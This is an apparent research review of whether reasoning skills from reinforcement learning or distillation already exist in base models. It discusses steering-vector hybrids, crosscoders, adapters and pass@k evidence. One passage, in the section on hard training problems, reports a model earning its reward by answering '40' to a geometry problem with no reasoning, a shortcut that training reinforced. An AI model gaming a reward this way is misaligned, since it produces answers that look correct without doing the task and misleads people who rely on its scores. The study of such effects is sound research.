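The abstract gives 11% for distilled models, but the four distilled pairs in the results average about 8.5%. The higher figure seems to include QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that the study otherwise lists separately because its training mixed the two methods. For the average of five pairs to be 11%, QwQ-32B would need to recover about 5 × 11 − 4 × 8.5 = 21%. The difference between the training methods is large whichever average is used.

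With the distilled pairs, the hybrids also steered more often but improved less. Steering happens where the two models in a pair disagree, so the reinforcement-learning models seem to have stayed closer to their base models than the distilled models did.

The training loss for the category vectors points the same way. It fell much lower for the models trained purely by reinforcement learning, which means the steered base model was better at predicting what those models wrote. Venhoff and colleagues describe this as independent of the accuracy results, but the hybrids use these vectors, so vectors that fit poorly would be expected to produce a poor hybrid too. The loss would also be lower for any reasoning model whose writing resembles the base model's, whether or not the vectors represent skills.

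### How the claim narrowed

The first version of the study, from October 2025, made a broader claim. It reported that hybrids recovered up to 91% of the gap and concluded that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in base training, while later training teaches them to use these mechanisms at the right time. It did not distinguish between reinforcement learning and distillation, and four of its five pairs were distilled. These were its results on MATH500:

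| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The 91% came from QwQ-32B, which this version treated as a product of reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues suggested that the two smallest models did badly because their steering directions were less clean. The final results make size an unlikely explanation, because the reinforcement-learning pairs average 76% even though they include models with only 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

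The split between training methods first appeared in an intermediate version of the abstract, which listed five models as trained by reinforcement learning and four as distilled. The five presumably included QwQ-32B, which has a group of its own in the final version.

The versions differ in more than their choice of models. The two larger distilled Qwen models had recovered close to 60% on MATH500 in 2025, yet the distilled pairs average 8.5% in the final version. In the first hybrid, the researchers tried several steering strengths for each token, and several lengths of preceding text to steer, then kept the candidate token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore directly influenced the wording. In the final hybrid, the small network sets the strength instead. The researchers also replaced the prompt for step-by-step reasoning with a bare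 question-and-answer format, so that any reasoning would have to come from the steering. Either change could have lowered the recovery for distilled models. How much a hybrid recovers depends on how researchers build it as well as on what the base model can do.

The first hybrid also used a general vector that was not tied to any category. To find out which parts mattered, Venhoff and colleagues removed or scrambled them one at a time for QwQ-32B on MATH500:

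| Version of the hybrid | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no steering | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector, with categories picked at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| General vector, with random directions in place of the category vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

The three partial versions are too close to tell apart with 500 problems. Adding category vectors to the general vector helped only when both the directions and the timing were right, which supports the idea that timing matters. However, the general vector alone produced 13.4 of the full hybrid's 21 points of improvement, and according to Venhoff and colleagues, it mostly makes the answers more self-contained and more like a teacher's explanation. Nearly two thirds of the gain behind the 91% figure therefore needed no information about which reasoning step to take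 when. This objection does not apply directly to the final version, which trains only category vectors and their strengths, although a category vector could also contain some general style.

The one published attempt by an outsider to repeat the work provides little evidence about the main claim, because it used a pair in which the base model was already better than the reasoning model, leaving no gap to recover. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’*, rebuilt the first hybrid for the smallest distilled pair and tested it on 500 word problems. The original study had found no improvement for this pair, with 83.8% for the base model and 80.8% for both the hybrid and the reasoning model. In the repeat, the base model scored 78.4%, the reasoning model 70.2% and the hybrid 59.4%, so steering made the base model much worse. Nasvytis used a program to extract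 and compare the final answers because grading with a language model was too expensive. The program sometimes rejected correct answers in an unusual format, but a more tolerant version did not change the order of the three models. A repeat with one of the reinforcement-learning pairs would be a much better test.

### Help from the reasoning model

The hybrid measures what a base model can do when its skills are triggered at the right moments, but those moments are chosen using a model that is better at the problems. Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 = 54. The reasoning model predicts 56, so the hybrid registers a disagreement and applies the vector for calculation. If 56 was the base model's second choice, the vector may be enough to produce it. The experiment would count this as a base model that could already multiply and lacked only the timing, even though the correction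 depended on the reasoning model predicting the right answer.

Two calculation categories make up about half of the steered tokens for the 32-billion-parameter ORZ model on MATH500, so this is a real possibility, though outright arithmetic corrections may not be common. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the predictions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning. The two versions agreed closely on tokens that were mostly numerals, operators and other mathematical notation. The tokens they disagreed on included many function words and words related to reasoning, along with some fragments of equations.

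The same team found a simpler way to make a base model perform like its reasoning version, which was trained with reinforcement learning. They let the base model write but replaced a small share of its tokens with ones sampled from the reasoning model. Accuracy rose with more replacements until it reached the reasoning model's level. Replacing a similarly small number of the reasoning model's tokens with ones from the base model lowered its accuracy to the base model's level. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that several ways of choosing which tokens to replace can recover the reasoning model's accuracy. The most efficient was to choose them by how much training had changed each token's log-probability.

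These experiments support Venhoff and colleagues' claim that the base model can generate most of a solution if something else makes a few of the choices. But they involve no categories of reasoning and no steering vectors. Since the category vectors are trained on the reasoning model's next tokens, a hybrid could be inserting those tokens indirectly. Researchers could check this by counting how often a steered token is the one the reasoning model preferred, and by inserting that token directly at the same positions. If nearly all the steered tokens matched and direct insertion worked no better than steering, there would be little reason to describe the vectors as reasoning skills.

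In 2025, Venhoff and colleagues replied to a version of this objection by arguing that 15 vectors cannot contain enough information to produce the right tokens for hundreds of different problems, so the vectors must be activating something the base model already has. This is a good argument against the vectors storing answers, but it is weaker when applied to the whole hybrid, because the reasoning model adds new information at every steered token. A choice among ten categories carries about 3.3 bits. If 6% of the tokens in a 500-token answer are steered, those 30 choices could carry up to about 100 bits, whereas a whole number from 1 to 1,000 takes only 10. Nothing suggests that the hybrid spells out answers this way, but the small number of vectors doesn't rule out substantial help from the reasoning model.

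The test with random directions is a better reply. The reasoning model still supplied its information in that test, but accuracy was no higher than with the general vector alone, so some of the effect must come from the particular directions. The same test would be useful on the reinforcement-learning pairs, because QwQ-32B's training was mixed.

Researchers can also train steering vectors without using a reasoning model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) did this by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The vectors are constant, so the same ones are added to the base model's activations at every token. In earlier work by the same group, training one vector at each layer had matched full training. A single vector at one layer also recovered much of the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

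This supports half of the slogan. If a few constant vectors can produce most of the improvement, the base model probably had most of the skills already. But a constant vector doesn't specify when to use each skill. Its effect depends on the text so far, so the base model's own activations must determine the timing. On this evidence, reinforcement learning may have taught the model less about timing than the hybrid suggests, and done more to make useful kinds of text likelier overall.

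Some of the improvement has even less to do with reasoning. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the gap to full training, mainly by making the answer start with the word "To". Adding "To" after the question raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, which is about three quarters of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gap. "To" probably leads into a sentence such as "To solve this, we need to…", which starts the model on a careful solution. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding word was "Step", and the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. A hybrid that gets a base model to open its answer well could improve accuracy partly in the same way.

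### Is the difference due to the training method?

The averages make the comparison between reinforcement learning and distillation look more controlled than it is. All four reinforcement-learning pairs use Qwen2.5 base models, which are unusually easy to improve on mathematics, as Liu and colleagues showed by removing a prompt template. None of the nine pairs includes a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning, so the 76% could partly reflect what Qwen put into its base training.

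The pairs also differ in how much there was to recover. At 1.5 billion parameters, the ORZ model solved 58.6% of MATH500 and the distilled model 93.4%. Bringing a base model up to 58.6% is much easier than bringing it up to 93.4%, whatever the training method. The distilled model also started from a different base model, Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra mathematical training. The closest match is at 32 billion parameters, where the ORZ model, the distilled model and QwQ-32B all started from Qwen2.5-32B, but these models still differ in their data and amount of training.

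The ORZ models and the distilled models also differ in the type of reasoning they use. None of the ten categories for ORZ-7B concerns doubt or backtracking, and neither do any of those for the smaller ORZ models. They cover the ordinary steps of a worked solution, such as stating a formula, substituting numbers and announcing the answer. Base models are trained on many textbooks that contain these steps. The distilled models have categories such as "metacognitive self-prompts", in which the model comments on its own thinking, and such comments are much rarer in ordinary text. The high recovery for reinforcement learning therefore shows mainly that Qwen base models already had the skills to write a good textbook solution. The ORZ models provide little evidence on whether the base models also had the skills for long, self-critical reasoning, apart from occasional cases such as the hybrid that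 rejected its first answer of 1.

Longer answers may put the distilled pairs at a further disadvantage. Venhoff and colleagues trained the category vectors on answers of at most 2,048 tokens. A distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which is not among the nine pairs, writes about 4,000 tokens on a typical MATH500 problem. If the other distilled models are similar, the training often covered only about the first half of the reasoning. A hybrid also has more chances to go wrong in a longer answer.

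In one distilled pair, the categories themselves look inadequate. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500, 82% of the steered tokens received the vector for restating the problem and 17% the one for metacognitive markers. Because the hybrid relied almost entirely on these two vectors, its failure to reproduce a strong reasoning model is weak evidence about the base model's skills.

A richer tool can reconstruct much more of what distillation adds. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) took the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and replaced its feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, with the base model's. Beside each block they added a small network, the adapter, with 8,192 latents that learned to supply what distillation had changed. The resulting model wrote answers as long as the reasoning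 model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the reasoning model's gain in accuracy over the base model.

The comparison with the hybrid is not quite fair, because the adapters leave the reasoning model's attention layers in place. But without the adapters, a model combining those layers with the base model's feed-forward blocks showed few signs of reasoning and only moderate gains on some mathematics tests.

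The adapters have about 229,000 latents over 28 layers, whereas Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid has at most 15 vectors. The 8.5% recovery therefore measures what a handful of vectors can do, and the other 91.5% doesn't necessarily consist of new skills. The adapters don't show that the skills were old either, since each latent stands for a computation that distillation changed. Venhoff and colleagues' plain-language summary overstates the result when it concludes from the failed hybrids that distillation taught models genuinely new skills. The safer conclusion is that distillation changed more than a few steering vectors can reproduce.

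All three tests are also mathematics tests. Venhoff and colleagues kept the test problems out of the training data, and their automatic grader agreed closely with human grading (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). This makes the accuracy figures more trustworthy, but mathematics tests alone can't show whether the same pattern holds for law, medicine or programming. The categories came from questions on many subjects, so the researchers could reuse them to build hybrids for some of these fields.

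### A reused direction and a failed hybrid

The hybrid of Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version recovered 3.5% of the gap on MATH500 in the 2025 hybrid study, and it again recovers almost nothing in the final version. One might expect this hybrid to work if distillation reuses what the base model has, because Ward and colleagues found that this base model already had a direction for backtracking.

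Ward and colleagues' vector induced backtracking in the distilled model but not in the base model, which Venhoff and colleagues steered. Ward and colleagues concluded that distillation added a link from an existing signal to backtracking. If they are right, a hybrid built on the base model would lack that link.

The two groups also use different standards for what the base model already has. Ward and colleagues count a direction as already present if the base model's activations contain it. Venhoff and colleagues define a reasoning mechanism as a vector that can bring about the behaviour in the base model, so a direction without that effect does not count. The two groups can therefore both be right when one says distillation reuses old representations and the other says it installs new mechanisms. In the terms used earlier, the new mechanism would be a new connection.

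The adapters give some idea of what such a link could look like, though in Qwen rather than Llama. Hu and colleagues traced words of hesitation such as "wait" to about 5,600 adapter latents, or 2.4% of the total. These latents were necessary and sufficient for the model to write such words. Hu and colleagues point out that although an adapter latent is a new computation, the representation that triggers it may already exist in the base model.

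Even a complete reuse of backtracking might not have helped the hybrid much. When Hu and colleagues removed the hesitation latents, answers became less than half as long, but accuracy did not fall on three of four tests. Most of the distilled model's gain in accuracy seems to come from something other than backtracking. In the Llama hybrid, the most frequent categories on MATH500 were restating the question and two kinds of calculation, and the base model alone had solved only 27.8% of the problems. To close a gap of 52 points, the vectors would have had to make the base model much better at mathematics, and a single backtracking direction it already had probably could not do that.

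The explanation could still be wrong about the link. Ward and colleagues' word count may have missed some backtracking in the steered base model, and Venhoff and colleagues report accuracy for the whole hybrid, which does not isolate the effect of any one behaviour. Researchers could test the link directly by adding it to the base model. They would train adapters for the Llama pair, keep only the latents that produce hesitation, and put them into the base model together with Ward and colleagues' vector. If the model backtracked more with both parts than with either alone, the old signal and the new link would both have been necessary.

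## Do reinforcement learning and imitation change a model in different ways?

Reinforcement learning seems to change a model's internal representations less than imitation does. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that trained the same base models both ways on the same problems, though its settings made imitation likely to cause the larger change. It is less certain that either method adds new concepts. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems its base model could not, and the answer seems to depend on the problems and on how many attempts each model gets.

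### One base model trained twice

Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models, but the two groups differed in many ways besides the training method. For a closer comparison, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by distillation from a larger Qwen3 model's correct solutions.

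The tests included two years of the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, and five sets of multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and common sense. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Test | Qwen3-4B base | Distilled | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B base | Distilled | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
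| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

Outside mathematics, the two methods differ partly because distillation lowered performance. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA by 47.5 points. Reinforcement learning improved Qwen3-4B a lot on CommonsenseQA and SciQ, but its other eight results on the general tests ranged from 1.5 points below the base model to 4.4 points above it. The largest gain, on CommonsenseQA, may overstate what the model learned. The test has five options per question, so the Qwen3 base model's 20.1% is about what guessing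 would give. The base model may have been able to answer many of the questions but failed to give the answers in the expected form.

Shi and colleagues compared the models internally by training a crosscoder on the middle layer for each pair of base and trained models. Most latents had directions of similar length in both models, regardless of the training method. But the distilled models had many latents almost exclusive to them, and distillation seemed to have removed some latents from their base models. The reinforcement-learning models had few latents of either kind.

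Latents from separately trained crosscoders are hard to match up, so Shi and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on all three models at once. They scored each latent by the share of its total length that belonged to each model, for example

share for reinforcement learning = ‖d_RL‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_distilled‖ + ‖d_RL‖)

Again, many latents belonged mainly to the distilled model and few to the reinforcement-learning model. A chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained in the same two ways, showed the same contrast.

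Shi and colleagues then listed the 50 latents most specific to the trained model at each of five points during training. In the distilled models, many latents on the first list stayed on the later ones. In the reinforcement-learning models, consecutive lists shared almost no latents until near the end. They conclude that distillation fixes its new latents early, while reinforcement learning keeps reorganising.

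The claim about constant reorganisation is weak. If reinforcement learning produces hardly any model-specific latents, the top 50 will be chosen from a large group of near-ties, and small random differences in training each crosscoder will change which ones are selected. We would then expect low overlap even if the model were barely changing. Training two crosscoders on the same checkpoint from different starting points would show how much of the turnover is noise.

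### How much of the contrast comes from the settings?

The crosscoders use the error-prone L1 penalty, and Shi and colleagues don't report latent scaling. The same penalty was used for both training methods, so it can't explain the contrast alone. But it can hide the weaker version of a shared concept, so training that changes the strength of many old concepts will make more of them falsely appear new. The results are good evidence that distillation changed these models more, but they don't reliably show how many concepts it added.

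Distillation also used a learning rate 50 times as high, so a gradient of the same size changed the weights more. Such settings are common for the two methods, but they make it hard to say what caused the difference. The distilled models also learned from another model's writing, while the others learned from their own. Researchers could separate these causes by having a base model imitate its own correct solutions at several learning rates. If its latents then changed as little as under reinforcement learning, the source of the text would matter more than the reward.

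Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, which avoids the main problem with the penalty, found no latents exclusive to a distilled Qwen model after further reinforcement learning. No latents had a latent-scaling ratio below 0.2 and only two had one below 0.4, compared with 13 and 55 for Gemma's medical training and 301 and 979 for Gemma's chat tuning. This supports the view that reinforcement learning adds little, but the models and data differ across these comparisons, and the Qwen model had already learned to reason by distillation.

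A different kind of evidence comes from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They tested whether a simple approximation around the base model predicts what a reinforcement-learning model does:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0)

Here θ_0 is the base model's weights and θ is the trained model's. The approximation treats each weight change as having a fixed effect, which the base model determines. It often worked well, and the models' internal representations drifted very little. But Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that supervised training works in nearly the same way, so such small changes may not be unique to reinforcement learning.

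### Fifty latents said to control generalisation

Shi and colleagues also tried to explain why training on mathematics helped with other subjects. For each of the five general tests, they collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. They measured how much more active each latent was in the reinforcement-learning model at the last token of the question, and kept the latents whose increase was at least 20% of the largest. In Qwen3-4B, 50 latents met this threshold on all five tests, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 16 did.

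Setting these latents to zero in the reinforcement-learning models made them fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Fixing the latents at a high value in the base models made those models answer 12.5% to 55.6% correctly. Shi and colleagues found similar effects on LogiQA and PIQA, two tests they had not used to choose the latents. They conclude that a small set of latents controls generalisation and that the base models already had the necessary knowledge.

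The choice of questions makes both results hard to interpret. The base model starts at 0% on them and the reinforcement-learning model at 100%, so any disturbance can only help the first and hurt the second. A base model knocked into guessing at random would gain 25 points where there are four options:

| Test | Gain from random guessing | Gain in Qwen3-4B | Gain in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
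| OpenBookQA | 25 | 36.3 | 12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 36.0 | 24.4 |
| HeadQA | About 25 | 21.2 | 14.3 |
| SciQ | 25 | 38.0 | 55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | About 25 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| LogiQA | 25 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| PIQA | 50 | 28.2 | 32.9 |

Seven of the 14 gains, including all four on the new tests, are no larger than guessing would produce. The gains on SciQ are harder to dismiss, but a disturbance might still have caused them by pushing the model towards its second choice, which is right more often than a random option.

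The 50 latents are only candidates, since Shi and colleagues report no control that fixes 50 random latents at the same value and counts how many answers change. They would also need to run the amplified base model on every question, because amplification may lose as many right answers as it gains.

### How little imitation can change

Other work makes imitation look like a smaller change than Shi and colleagues' crosscoders suggest. Much of it uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave a model's weights alone and train a small addition to them. In the smallest version, rank 1, each weight matrix W becomes

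W + b aᵀ

where a and b are vectors. The addition detects one direction in its input, a, and writes one direction into its output, b.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 addition to each of 448 weight matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 reasoning texts written by R1. This training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 23% to 50%, while retraining all the weights raised it to 60%. The additions achieved 73% of the gain from full retraining on AIME 2024, 86% on MATH500 and 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

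This suggests that the model needed little new machinery to reason at length. But it was already a chat model rather than a base model, and the adapter, at under 0.03% of the model's size, can still have close to 10 million parameters. The experiment provides even less evidence about what each direction does. Many of the directions looked interpretable, including one for the word "Wait", but steering with them gave inconclusive results. They had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times their normal strength, and the model then tended to backtrack.

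Hu and colleagues had a language model sort 7,000 of the latents in their transcoder adapters for a distilled Qwen model:

- About 48% looked like ordinary language latents, active on punctuation or common words.
- Another 37% were active on technical content in mathematics, science and code.
- Only 8.6% were directly about reasoning, for example promoting "Wait" or detecting that the model was revisiting an assumption.

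Hu and colleagues suggest that distillation may have added more knowledge of particular subjects than mechanisms for reasoning. This interpretation is rough, because a latent active on algebra could still help the model decide what to do next. They also sorted latents using worked solutions to technical problems, where technical latents will naturally be common.

A study of much smaller models found that imitation can pass on the style of reasoning without the benefit. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, distilled three models with at most a billion parameters, using rank-16 adapters. For each source of training text they blended the weights of a reasoning model and a chat model:

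θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_reasoning + λ θ_chat

As λ rises, the blended teacher suddenly stops writing out its reasoning. Adapters trained on text from before that point shared about 5 to 8 of their 16 directions, and adapters trained on later text mostly lacked those shared directions.

Removing the shared directions cut words such as "wait" and "recheck" to about 3% or 4% of their usual frequency. Unlike Shi and colleagues, Kim and colleagues also ran a control, in which they removed random directions with the same total strength from the same adapter. This left these words at 24% to 29% of their usual frequency for two of the three pairs of teachers, but at only 4% for the third, so for that pair removing the shared directions had barely more effect than removing random ones.

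Adding the directions to a model trained on short answers was no more conclusive. At twice their normal weight, the directions made the model write many reflective words early on, but it then tended to repeat itself and rarely finished an answer. None of the edits raised average accuracy above that of the untrained models. Kim and colleagues therefore found where an adapter stores a writing style, but a larger model may store the ability to reason well somewhere else.

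### Backtracking at the wrong time

A model that has learned to backtrack can still do it at the wrong time. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the distilled Qwen model has correctly found that two number bases, 21 and 49, add up to 70, yet its most likely next word is "Wait". They traced this prediction mainly to latents that promote hesitation, which in turn depended on the base model's own processing and on latents that are active on the prompt's fixed formatting tokens. No adapter latent seemed to check the answer or represent doubt about it.

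Doubt could still have played a part. The tracing method treats the base model's computation as background, so if the base model already had a signal for low confidence, that signal would not show up separately.

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence of bad timing in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*. They changed only the first word of the answer in several R1-distilled models, including the Llama model that Ward, Lin and colleagues studied. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" led to long answers with backtracking, while "To" led to short, direct ones.

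When left to choose between reasoning at length and answering directly, the models often chose badly. They tended to reason at length when asked for the capital of a country, but did better when made to answer directly. They mostly answered directly when asked for 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12. Starting the response with "Okay" improved performance on such questions by up to 60%. The models' choice correlated more with irrelevant features of the wording than with what the problem required.

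The training data may explain this. DeepSeek trained these models on direct solutions from one model and backtracking solutions from another, and nothing in a problem indicated which style its solution would use. A model can lower its training loss by learning accidental cues that won't help it with new problems.

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues tested this idea on school mathematics, with half the solutions in words and half in Python code. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, the models' choice between words and code became more and more predictable, and repeated attempts at a problem became less useful. The models kept a balance between the two, and repeated attempts lost much less of their usefulness, when each problem came with both kinds. In an artificial task about following paths through a graph, adding a short reason for each choice of path also prevented this loss.

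Distillation can therefore teach a model how to backtrack along with a poor rule for when to do it. The same could happen under reinforcement learning, since the graph task led to a similar loss there. But reinforcement learning scores the model's own choices, so a rule that often leads to wrong answers should become less likely.

### Can reinforcement learning solve new problems?

If reinforcement learning mostly changes when a model uses its skills, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

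pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many real models in 2025. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarises their results as showing that reinforcement learning improved accuracy for small k, but that the trained models were often worse than their base models for large k. One reading is that training only "sharpens" the base model by making its likelier solutions even more likely.

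The pattern still appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3-14B in which reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64. It concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but does not enable it to reach new ones. One training run and an experiment that cost about three dollars are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

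Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested sharpening directly. They used a sampling method that aims to raise the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, which strongly favours answers the base model was already likely to give. On MATH500, this improved Qwen3-4B-Base by about 2 points, compared with 13 for reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems it gave no consistent gain, though the sampler left more answers unfinished, so a better sampler might improve results more.

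Borrowing a few choices from the trained model worked much better. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, Zhang and colleagues inserted the trained model's. This affected about 4% of tokens:

| Method on the AIME problems | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
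| Same opening, then the base model's own top choice wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

A single opening word accounted for more than a third of the gain. The later choices mattered more, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their benefit. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. So most of the improvement in accuracy doesn't require the loss of variety that usually comes with it.

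A model can learn to solve new problems even if its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked only the problems that the model could not solve at the start. Some became solvable during training, even though standard training tends to lower the overall score. Losses on other problems can outweigh gains on a few hard ones in the average.

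The results of training on hard problems look contradictory. The same study found that training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. The model can still earn a reward on such a problem if a later attempt succeeds. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that problems the model had failed eight times were the least useful and often harmful. In one case, the model earned its reward by answering "40" to a geometry problem without any reasoning, and training then reinforced this shortcut.

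These studies measured different things, since the second looked mainly at accuracy on a single attempt. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile their results. In their experiments, training on hard problems did the most to extend what a model could solve, but long training on them made it forget how to solve easier ones. The gains are visible on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has little to forget, but forgetting can hide them in mathematics because base models have already seen so much of it.

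Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small skills until the model can chain them into solutions the base model lacked. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but it would have seemed unable to solve the whole problem.

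*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a capability is new only if the base model would fail however many times it tried. This is very hard to satisfy because language models normally give every token some probability, so a base model could in principle produce any correct answer by luck. Any limit on the number of attempts is arbitrary, but a definition with a limit is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a model can do something.

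By that looser standard, reinforcement learning does sometimes let a model solve new problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites ProRL, which ran reinforcement learning for unusually long and reported lasting gains on some difficult coding problems and unfamiliar tasks, with plateaus on others. The ProRL model is the one in which Minder and colleagues found no new latents with their better crosscoder. The crosscoder may have missed some, but if it didn't, the model learned to solve new problems without learning new concepts, at least at the layer they examined.
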